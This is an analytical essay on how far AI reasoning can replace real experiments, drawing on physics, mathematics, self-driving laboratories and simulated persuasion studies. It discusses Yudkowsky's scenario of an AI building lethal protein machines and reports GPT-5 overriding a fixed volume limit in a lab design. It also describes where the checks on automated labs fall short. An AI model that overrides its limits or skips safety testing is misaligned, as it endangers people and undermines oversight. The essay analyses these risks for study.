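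The gravitational attraction between the apples is far too small for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. With no other forces, each would move just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a smaller distance because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed 160 kg balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Those conditions don't arise by accident, so a longer video wouldn't help.

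One reply is that titotal attacks the claim that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely, when Yudkowsky said only that the AI would consider it. titotal admits that other readings are possible. Another reply is that general relativity may look as simple as Newton's theory to a mind used to curved geometry. Even then, "things accelerate downwards" is simpler than either theory and fits three frames just as well. The most important reply comes from titotal himself, who points out that no real AI would have so little information. An AI that has read a physics textbook starts with the results of Cavendish's experiment and thousands of others, so the interesting disputes are about questions that no experiment has yet addressed.

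### Two limits on what cleverness can save

Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, but no vehicle can cut it below the hour spent in the shop. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Let f be the share of its time that goes on experiments, s the factor by which thinking speeds up, and k the factor by which experimental time shrinks. The project then speeds up by

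1 / ((1 − f)/s + f/k).

Suppose experiments take two thirds of a project's time and thinking takes the rest. Infinitely fast thought would make the project only 1.5 times as fast. If better reasoning also cut the number of experiments to a tenth, 1/15 of the original time would remain, and the project would go 15 times as fast. For the project to go 1,000 times as fast, better reasoning would have to cut experimental time by a factor of at least 667. A very fast thinker therefore gains much more from choosing experiments well than from thinking even faster.

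How few experiments can it get away with? *That Alien Message* itself states the relevant limit, which is that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely hypotheses, it takes three halvings, or three bits, to get down to one. Three yes-or-no tests are enough if they never err. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it supplies at most

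1 + 0.1 × log2(0.1) + 0.9 × log2(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Dividing 3 by 0.53 gives 5.7, so even the most intelligent agent needs at least about six tests on average to pick the right hypothesis reliably, and more to be nearly certain.

Better reasoning can still change the numbers in this calculation. If a close reading of old data shows that one hypothesis is 90% likely and the other seven share the rest, only 0.75 bits of information are missing, and the minimum falls to 1.4 tests. If all eight hypotheses are equally likely but a better design cuts the error rate to 1%, the minimum is 3.3. A measurement with eight clearly different outcomes might identify the right hypothesis in one test. Running six tests in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tests. If each test has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the six together have an almost 6% chance, so prior evidence that makes most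 of them unnecessary also removes most of that risk.

### Whether inventions need trial and error

A machine may be harder to get right by thought alone than a theory like relativity. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which an AI orders proteins by email and they assemble into microscopic machines that kill everyone. Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) objects that the machines would have to work without the trial and error that human inventors need.

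Sokolsky's evidence is how long people took to develop inventions that had little earlier work to build on. It took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, and 36 from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. Famous quick projects, such as an American fighter plane that took 143 days in the Second World War, relied on decades of earlier engineering. An AI would also depend on human labor and on existing factories, which can take 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into a computer chip. Sokolsky guesses that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without people.

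Readers of Sokolsky's post raised good objections to the 30-year figure. For much of the time it took to develop submarines, hardly anyone was working on them, and other inventions had to wait for better materials. An AI would start with today's physics and chemistry. If it could predict how some proteins behave but not others, it could also build with the predictable ones, even if that made the design more complicated. One reader agreed that a major new technology would take lots of trial and error, but doubted that an AI would take as long as people do.

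Limits on prediction can also disappear quickly. Sokolsky pointed out that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, couldn't handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3 could handle both by 2024. But knowing a protein's shape is far from enough to know whether a machine made of proteins will work, and calculating everything from the laws of physics isn't feasible. Storing the exact quantum state of just 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each dimension would take 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and they need experiments to find out where those approximations fail.

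The 30-year figure looks like a weak guess, but the point about untested designs is stronger. If a plan depends on five new parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of working the first time, the whole plan has a 33% chance. More intelligence raises each part's chance, and so does testing the parts one by one, as engineers normally do.

### Office work and the shortage of practice

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that an AI can do its trial and error in a simulator only if real data has been used to make the simulator accurate. He was responding to a reader, Isaac King, who argued that the real world, like chess, follows simple deterministic rules, so an AI could practise in a simulated world the way DeepMind's AlphaZero practised chess against itself. By 2021 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, but it had also driven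 20 million on real roads and used them to check and improve the simulation. It still had trouble with situations like a police officer directing traffic, where a simulator has to predict what a person will do.

In November 2026, Lee extended the idea of the sim-to-real gap to office work. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred to a real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to transfer, because small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can ruin the technique. Walking is easier because the floor stays still. Lee thinks most professions are more like hammering, since they involve clients, colleagues and other people who react.

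The best evidence against Lee is a benchmark he discusses himself. In OpenAI's GDPval, a model receives the documents for a professional task, such as a spreadsheet of purchase orders to check for errors, and must produce a finished document. The best model scored 47.6% when the benchmark came out in 2025, and today's best score more than 85%. Office work that consists of turning one document into another therefore seems quite trainable. GDPval doesn't test whether a model can find out from a reluctant colleague which orders are missing. Lee also points out that AI has had a modest effect outside programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but that could partly be because firms are slow to adopt it.

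Reed (2026) makes a similar but broader argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He disputes the idea that once AI systems can do AI research, superintelligence in every field will soon follow from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed expects such a data centre to produce AI that excels on its own tests but does much less well outside them.

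He starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. As evidence, he cites models that beat law graduates on the bar exam but lost at noughts and crosses, and a supplier of training environments whose engineers spend a week fixing each weakness they find. I think this is broadly right, but some skill carries over to tasks they haven't practised. In the furnace experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol did somewhat better than chance even on compounds that had no published recipe.

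Reed also argues that AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on for most tasks. The internet is full of writing about negotiation, but it has few step-by-step records of negotiations. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. He says that even if future models have better sample efficiency, meaning that they learn more from each example, this won't help when there are no relevant examples.

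There is often more data that an AI could learn from without experiments. Many companies have recordings, emails and logs that they haven't shared, and Reed himself expects the owners of such data to gain power. He also suggests that an AI company could pay workers to wear cameras. That would be slow and expensive, but the AI could learn by observation, without taking any risky actions. It would struggle to find the best action if the workers never tried it.

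On simulation, Reed argues that an AI in a data centre can't easily tell whether it is improving, because its tests are imperfect. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automated graders accept on a popular programming benchmark. Physics benchmarks have a similar problem. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong and found that only 12 contained real physics errors by the model, The News reports in *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). A model trained against the faulty tests would have been rewarded for mistakes. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed adds that some data, such as what people will pay for a new product, don't exist until someone offers them the product.

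Some of his examples don't support his argument well. He says that language models are poor at the card game Dominion, and that his own plans for the board game Twilight Imperium fail within minutes. But both games have complete written rules, so an AI could practise them inside a data centre. Programs have mastered poker and Stratego through self-play, even though both involve hidden information and bluffing. An AI can't practise that way against a particular group of friends with their own habits and grudges.

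The strongest objection to Reed is continual learning, or learning on the job. An AI doesn't need to know everything before it is deployed if it can learn very quickly afterwards. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a learner without testing it on a varied set of real problems. I'm less sure, since researchers can generate many varied artificial problems, and OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation that could then solve a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. But even a fast learner has to learn some things in the real world, which is Reed's main point. Continual learning shortens irreducible exploration, though the AI still has to make the first few attempts, when it knows least about what could go wrong.

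### Mathematics, where the checker is the whole environment

Mathematics has none of these obstacles, and AI has advanced very quickly there. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the greatest open problem in the field (Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller, *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?*, New York Times, republished by udn). Earlier that year, Google DeepMind's systems solved nine problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open, two of which had stood for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

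The DeepMind systems used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Whether a proof is valid depends only on what is written in it, not on hidden facts or how anyone might react. The sim-to-real gap is essentially zero because, for finding proofs, Lean is the real environment rather than a model of it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant.

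AI systems do explore in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated another hundred million by trial and error, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). The system can explore without caution because a failed proof wastes only a little computing time and no mistake is irreversible.

Theoretical physics is similar when the question is what an existing theory implies. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how a group of physicists got stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that, more recently, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems that typically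 take a leading physicist about a day, for under $3 per correct answer.

Reasoning alone can't establish which theory is true of our universe. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working extensively with GPT-6 Astra, proposed a new approach to quantum gravity. IO+ reports that the approach reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, and that other physicists had mixed reactions. Even if the mathematics is flawless, rival theories may match the same known results. To choose between them, physicists need an observation for which the theories make different predictions, and they don't have one yet for quantum gravity.

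### Learning from experience, and the brake it may provide

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that AI systems will come to learn mainly by acting. They argue that a system that imitates people can become competent but is unlikely to surpass them in many important fields, because human data doesn't contain new discoveries.

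Much current training relies on a person judging an answer before anyone has acted on it. One proposal is to use "grounded" rewards instead, which measure what happened. An expert who reads a cake recipe is guessing whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats it can report whether it was. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People would still set the goals, and their feedback would adjust how the system combines these signals.

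Their deeper argument is that a system trained on human thought inherits human errors. A system trained on thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton say, an agent would become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

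The claim that an agent learning only from existing records is trapped in an echo chamber is somewhat too strong. Records of Mercury's orbit conflicted with Newton's theory for decades before Einstein explained the discrepancy, so a good enough reasoner could have found the flaw from those records alone. An agent is trapped only when the records contain nothing that conflicts with its mistaken belief. AlphaProof also adds little support to the case for real-world action, since all its experience came from software.

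Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they also see a safety benefit in the time that physical experiments take, which "may provide a natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself. They give drug trials as an example. Moderna made its first batch of Covid-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December 2020, about 11 months after the sequencing. Testing on people took up most of that time.

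The need to wait for real-world experiments slows progress little or not at all in several important areas. It doesn't slow mathematics, and it hardly slows programming, where a computer can run the code and return the result at once. Much of AI research is programming, so the work that could speed up AI the most is limited mainly by the supply of computing power. People can also give feedback quickly when they are online, as Cursor's users do.

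Some physical experiments are fast too. The News describes a Yale laboratory where Claude shapes laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the data. It can do in one night what would take a person a week. When a single experiment can't go any faster, an AI with enough equipment can run hundreds at once.

The need for experiments slows down only those who wait for the results. A developer under competitive pressure, or an AI that doesn't care about the damage, can skip the trial and use the untested design. Untested designs will fail more often, and the failures will happen at full scale.

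## Learning from laboratory experiments

An AI that runs hundreds of experiments at once usually does so in a self-driving laboratory, where robots handle the materials and software decides what to try next. Several of these laboratories published results in 2025 and 2026 that give some evidence of how many experiments good reasoning can make unnecessary. The results also include a fair number of mistakes, which matter to anyone who plans to let software choose experiments.

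### One turn of the loop

*ChemOS*, which presents software for running such laboratories, defines a closed loop as one in which each measurement refines a model that then recommends the next experiment. In older automated chemistry, researchers fixed the whole list of experiments before starting, so a person could check it first and remove anything dangerous. In a closed loop, most of the experiments haven't been chosen when the work begins, so no one can check them all in advance.

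OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, ran one of the largest loops so far. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 searched for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Each round went as follows:

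1. GPT-5 proposed a plate of 384 small wells, with 78 recipes repeated four times each and some controls.
2. A program checked the design against written rules on which reagents were in stock, how much of each was allowed and how many repeats were needed.
3. Ginkgo's software translated the design into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots filled each well with 20 microlitres of mixture and kept the plate at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
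5. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so the brightness shows how much of it the well made.
6. GPT-5 received the results and wrote a notebook entry about the trends, the surprises and its new hypotheses.
7. It then designed the next round.

AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives more of this work to AI. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its separate language-model agents for planning, searching the literature, explaining poor results, tracking reagents, writing the robots' code, and running and validating that code. Because an agent translates the plan into code, AutoDNA has to run checks both before and after that step.

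### Promising recipes and uncertain ones

GPT-5 picked its next experiments by reasoning in words. Takahara and colleagues point out that self-driving laboratories more typically use a statistical optimiser to make this choice. The standard method is Bayesian optimisation.

It starts with a statistical model that predicts a result for every untried recipe, along with a margin of error. The model assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so the margin is narrow near recipes that the laboratory has already tried and wide far away from them. A scoring rule then decides which recipe to try. One common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. If m is the predicted result minus the best so far, and s is the standard deviation of the prediction, then

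expected improvement = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. For recipe A, which closely resembles earlier successes, the model predicts 72% with a standard deviation of 2. For recipe B, which is unlike anything tried before, it predicts 65% with a standard deviation of 12. A scores 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 ≈ 2.2, and B scores −5 × 0.338 + 12 × 0.366 ≈ 2.7, so the laboratory tries B first. A has an 84% chance of setting a new record and B only 34%, but B could beat the record by much more. If B then yields 58%, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and reduces their standard deviations, and the laboratory probably tries A next. If B's standard deviation had been 8 instead of 12, B would have scored only 1.3 and the laboratory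 would have tried A first.

The method can work poorly when results change abruptly. In the lithium cobalt oxide experiments, Takahara and colleagues' agent found a sharp temperature threshold for crystal growth and a narrow best range, from 650 to 690 °C. After several failed films just below the threshold, a model that assumes smooth changes could predict more failures just above it.

The rule creates a safety problem because it gives extra credit for uncertainty. The recipes with the widest margins of uncertainty are those least like anything the laboratory has tried, so people also know least about their dangers. The formula does not count a fire as worse than a poor yield, so designers have to add that separately.

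### When the first attempt works

Google has produced some of the best evidence that a laboratory AI may need very little exploration. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Deep Think to adapt recipes for growing one-layer-thick films of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide) to a particular laboratory's constraints. The model adapted the recipes in minutes, and all three films grew at the first attempt.

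Three successes are a small sample. A method that works 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The three semiconductors are also among the most studied materials of their kind, so the model could draw on many published recipes and mainly had to fit them to the equipment. Fitting recipes to equipment is still a useful skill, and it replaced trial runs people might otherwise have made.

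The same researchers had a harder time with a less familiar problem. They wanted a safer way to make an MXene, a material made of very thin sheets of titanium and carbon. The usual method requires etching with toxic chemicals. Google's Co-Scientist system designed a way to grow the material from gases in a semi-automated furnace. According to TechFeed, people led this work and gave the system 25 rounds of feedback. The furnace produced a layered material that resembles the target, but the researchers need more experiments to confirm its atomic structure.

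The contrast suggests that reasoning saves the most runs where others have already done many similar ones. Van Tilborg and colleagues' furnace tests showed hints of the same pattern. Even when a recipe worked at the first attempt, the researchers had to grow the film to find out that the recipe was good and not merely plausible.

### What only the runs revealed

GPT-5 designed its first round for Ginkgo with no examples and no earlier results, so those 7,502 recipes reflect what it had learned in training. It identified ready-made nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, as a major cost and suggested cheaper ingredients from which the mixture could make them. Several of its suggestions were also in a Stanford laboratory's record-holding recipe, which it had not yet seen. But training had not given it the right amounts, and the best recipes came only after several rounds.

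Some of the problems the runs revealed had little to do with biology. In the first round, wells with the same recipe could differ by more than 40%, according to GPT-5's notebook. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients so that the machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. After this, the typical variation fell to 17%. The model could not have learned how a particular dispenser handles a particular bottle of maltodextrin by reading about protein synthesis.

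The containers mattered even more. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the mixture there. Another recipe also made 3.04 grams in tubes and 0.72 in the plates, though the plate result is uncertain because its repeats had a standard deviation of 0.38. Researchers already knew that oxygen affects the yield, so a good reasoner could have predicted a drop, but its size for each recipe had to be measured.

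Running many experiments doesn't necessarily show what causes what. In the last round, recipes with the additive spermidine made a median of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 chose which recipes got spermidine, and it may have tended to add it to recipes that would have done well anyway. Smith and colleagues say the model's explanations still need experimental validation.

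A recipe for growing crystals with one metal can fail with a similar one. *Anisotropic Magnetic and Transport Properties of RAlGe (R = Y, Gd-Tm, Lu)* (2026) describes a single recipe that produced crystals of aluminium and germanium with each of eight metals. Two of them, thulium and lutetium, sit on either side of ytterbium in the periodic table, but the same or similar recipes have so far failed with ytterbium. A chemist might have suspected trouble, because ytterbium often gives up two electrons where its neighbours give up three, but someone still had to try it to find out.

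Differences between machines don't always matter, though. *Recent progress on liquid transport growth of quantum materials* (2026) reports no significant difference in quality when the same crystal was grown in two types of furnace. The researchers usually measure the temperatures along an empty tube before growing anything. This shows them how each furnace heats without using up a sample, and an AI that moves to a new machine could do the same.

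### Fewer experiments or just faster ones

The number of experiments went up at Ginkgo, where the project tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. *Infrastructure First* (2026) puts the usual human pace at a few experiments per day, and rarely more than about ten reactions in organic chemistry. At ten a day, one person would need more than 14 working years to test that many recipes. The project cut the cost of protein to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

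It isn't clear that GPT-5's reasoning saved any runs. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the model got internet access, data-analysis tools and the Stanford paper. But the staff had just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Nobody ran a comparison campaign that gave an ordinary optimiser the same robots and reagents. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that the right comparison is a strong system without a language model, and this seems correct. In van Tilborg and colleagues' replayed campaign, the language model's lead over a simple statistical model was gone by the second round.

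AutoDNA's results are also mostly about speed. When asked to improve a method for building DNA one letter at a time, its agents found two candidate washing solutions in the literature and tested both. They then added a soap-like chemical and raised the concentrations of several ingredients, which brought the yield above 98% per letter. They stopped after an attempt to shorten the reaction lowered the yield. The final average was 97.7%, about as good as human experts had managed. Wu and colleagues don't show that the agents needed fewer trials than the experts, but merging two similar procedures cut the time from 1,435 minutes to 399, with the robots doing the same chemistry in parallel.

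The system's longest task was storing data in DNA and reading it back. In the 2025 version, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 machine steps, and the agents recovered the data correctly. The version that appeared in *Nature* in November 2026 took 11,382 operations, as Nakamura (中村, 2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. Humans only had to restock reagents and service the hardware, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). The system had a great deal of autonomy, but the task required little exploration because it consisted of carrying out known chemistry reliably.

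A faster laboratory can also produce doubtful results faster. The A-Lab in Berkeley makes new inorganic materials about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. In 2023 its scientists reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. If an automated lab misinterprets its measurements, the errors also affect which experiments it runs next.

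Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts that validating AI-generated ideas will become a bottleneck for science. Better reasoning could therefore increase the total number of experiments even as each question needs fewer, because there would be many more ideas worth testing. Estimates of the danger of AI experiments should use the total number, not the number per question.

### Slow experiments and the ones that simulation replaced

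The six 20-hour incubations at Ginkgo add up to five days, but the campaign took six months, so the chemistry accounted for only a small part of the time. A laboratory with enough robots and better preparation could go many times faster, even if the chemistry were no faster.

Other experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. To find out whether a treatment lengthens the lives of mice, researchers must wait two or three years for the mice to die. Testing whether a plant can survive three winters takes three winters. Using more mice or more plots makes the answer more precise, but it doesn't produce the answer sooner.

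Researchers can sometimes make a material age faster by heating it. If the reaction that wears out the material doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise, 60 days at 65 °C age it as much as 60 × 2^4 = 960 days at 25 °C. This works only if the heat speeds up the same reaction and doesn't start a new one, which the researchers may have to confirm with a slow test at 25 °C.

Doctors often use an early sign in place of the outcome they care about, and this can seriously mislead them. In the 1980s, they gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, expecting to prevent deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Repeating a quick experiment that measured only heartbeats could not have revealed this.

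Simulation has replaced some experiments outright, most famously in finding the shapes of proteins. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it in minutes, often accurately enough to use. It can do this because it learned from the Protein Data Bank, where researchers had been sharing their results since 1971. The archive held around 170,000 structures, nearly all from experiments, and most fields have nothing like it.

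Smaller simulators also need some real data. *Finite-element reconstruction of molten-zone dynamics and chemical segregation* (2026) models the growth of a nickel-manganese-gallium crystal from a narrow band of molten metal. The researchers found that the crystal solidifies at a varying speed even when the crucible moves at a constant one, and that this variation explained most of the crystal's uneven composition. Their model depended on measurements of real crystals, and they checked it against a sample cooled suddenly partway through growth. With the model, growers may need fewer trial runs.

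Old experiments can also yield new answers. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes researchers who wanted to know how fast one compound spreads through another when molten. Instead of paying for another flight, they used Bayesian optimisation to search through simulation settings until the simulation matched crystals already grown on the International Space Station.

### What can go wrong when the loop chooses

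A chemical search can run into mixtures that heat up, catch fire or give off gas. Small samples limit the damage. A violent reaction that may only ruin a plate at 20 microlitres could kill someone in a large vessel. Going from 20 microlitres to 20 litres also leaves each litre with only a hundredth as much surface to lose heat through, because the volume grows a millionfold. Staying cool in 10,000 wells therefore doesn't show that a recipe is safe in a tank, where it may overheat.

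Equipment is easier to damage but easier to replace. AutoDNA's coding agent once left out the step that transfers the reagents, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells, but it found and fixed the error before the run. When a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab, work stops and a graduate student gets a message and can log in remotely to look through the cameras. Stopping is a good response to a jammed rack, but it may be a bad one if a reaction is heating up and the robot was about to cool it.

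Some failures don't set off any alarm. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, gradual drift and sample mix-ups among the problems that make a real biology experiment differ from one on paper. If a robot swaps two samples, the optimiser may learn that a bad recipe is good or that a dangerous one is safe.

An experiment's product can itself be hazardous. An optimiser that considers only yield scores a poisonous compound as highly as a harmless one with the same yield. In biology, skills that improve a useful procedure could also help someone do harm. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its results may have implications for biosecurity, which it says it assesses under its own safety framework. Checks on volumes and stock levels would not catch either problem.

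### How well the checks worked

The Ginkgo checks strictly tested whether the robots could physically carry out each design. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail. They found basic flaws in two of the 480 plates that ran in the six main rounds. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, so the wells held more than they should have. In the other, it made a unit conversion error, and every well contained only glucose and ribose. The researchers found both flaws after the plates had run, and added a rule to prevent the first from recurring.

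Two flawed plates in 480 is an excellent record when a flaw means losing one plate, but it would be a poor one if a flaw could cause an explosion. Even 480 runs without an accident would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an accident rate of about 0.6%, or about six accidents in 1,000 plates.

Checks that exist only as instructions to a language model are weaker. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that turns a chemist's request into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. The researchers put most of the robot's limits in the model's prompt and admit that this doesn't guarantee compliance. Ordinary code then translates the procedure into robot instructions, and a person has to verify it before it runs.

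The researchers tested 20 versions of AutoLabs ten times each on five experiments. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. One typical error involved an ingredient supplied as a 1% solution, so the robot had to add 200 microlitres of the solution to get 2 microlitres of the ingredient. GPT-4o treated the solution as pure, which delivers a hundredth of the intended dose. Treating a pure chemical as a 1% solution would deliver 100 times too much.

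Having the model review its own procedure reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The robot accepted the instruction files for four of the five experiments every time and had occasional trouble with the fifth. R&D World reports that the robot fully carried out only two of the five. A file that loads may still describe the wrong experiment, so the number of experiments carried out is more informative than the number of files accepted.

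The value of human sign-off depended on the reviewer's expertise. AutoLabs did much better with an expert engineer's help than on its own, but even the expert overlooked a missing stirring speed, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a stray delay that spoiled a timed experiment. When people without that expertise answered the system's questions, the results were worse than when it used its own judgement. A laboratory that relies on sign-off should therefore test its reviewers, for example by slipping known errors into the procedures they review.

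There is little evidence so far that a second AI works well as a reviewer. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. The best recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs. Smith and colleagues were looking for good designs, so their result is weak evidence about whether such a reviewer could spot dangerous ones.

The most dependable protection is probably a narrow search space, because a robot can't mix chemicals that it doesn't have. GPT-5 could use only listed reagents in permitted amounts. When it asked for new ones, people decided what to buy. But the best recipe may need something that isn't on the list, and several of the reagents GPT-5 requested ended up in the top recipes. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes dependence on controlled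 search spaces as a limitation of self-driving laboratories. Wu and colleagues likewise see an advantage in letting AutoDNA's agents construct their own search space, because they can find options that experts might overlook. Those options could include hazards that the experts overlooked too, so someone should assess each new ingredient, and how it might react with those already available, before the loop can use it.

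## Learning how to persuade people

An AI system that learns to persuade by trying out arguments on people changes their minds, and nobody can fully undo that. Practising on simulated people would be much safer, if they reacted as real people do.

### Simulated audiences

To simulate a person, researchers usually give a language model a description, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and ask how that person would respond. In the best-known success, from 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the average effects in 70 survey experiments that measured how a message or scenario changed people's answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. It was about 0.9 for unpublished experiments, so GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing memorized results.

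Simulations of particular individuals, or digital twins, have done much worse. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies and compared each twin with its human on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins came no closer to the real answers than simulations given only 14 demographic facts about each person, although they were somewhat better at ranking people.

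Both results can be true, because predicting an average is easier than predicting an individual's response. Suppose message A persuades 60 out of 100 people and message B persuades 40. A simulator given only those two figures can predict exactly how many people each message will persuade, but not which people.

Some errors also cancel out when researchers compare two averages. If a simulator makes everyone ten points too liberal both with and without the message, its estimate of the message's effect can still be right. The digital twins often got the averages themselves wrong. Their average answers missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from surveying only eight people.

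Familiarity probably matters too. Survey experiments with short written messages are a standard format in social science, while Peng and colleagues used new material on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. Even averages can be hard to predict in other fields. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which the correlation was only about 0.5. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Simulated audiences may therefore be unreliable for identifying messages that won't work.

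A persuader also needs to know how people change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. Six language models then simulated each participant. When the models knew a participant's real starting view, five of the six showed no consistent bias, but they were wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When they had to guess the starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed.

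The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but usually by less. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing barely correlated with the real participants' rankings. This is a serious defect in a practice audience, because a persuader mainly wants to know which argument will work. But the real participants also disagreed with each other, so even a model that matched their average ranking would have predicted individuals poorly.

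Some safety tests already rely on simulated audiences. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which models tried to persuade another model, o4-mini, playing a voter. Nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. If simulated people change their minds too readily, as Pohl and colleagues found, these scores may be poor evidence of how real voters would respond.

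Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match between simulated and real people on one task can't rule out systematic errors on the next. They see more promise in using simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, or in combining simulated and real answers statistically. Suppose a model predicts that a message will move 10,000 simulated people by eight points on average. Researchers also try the message on a random sample of 200 real people and find that the model's predictions for them were three points too high on average. They subtract three from eight to correct the model's bias and report an effect of five points.

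How many real participants this saves depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With unlimited simulated answers and the best possible weighting, the number needed falls by a fraction r^2, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. At the digital twins' average correlation of 0.20, a study that needed 1,000 people would still need 960. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number.

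### Contests with human experts

Experiments on real people have shown that AI can already be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 persuasion targets. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking to an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

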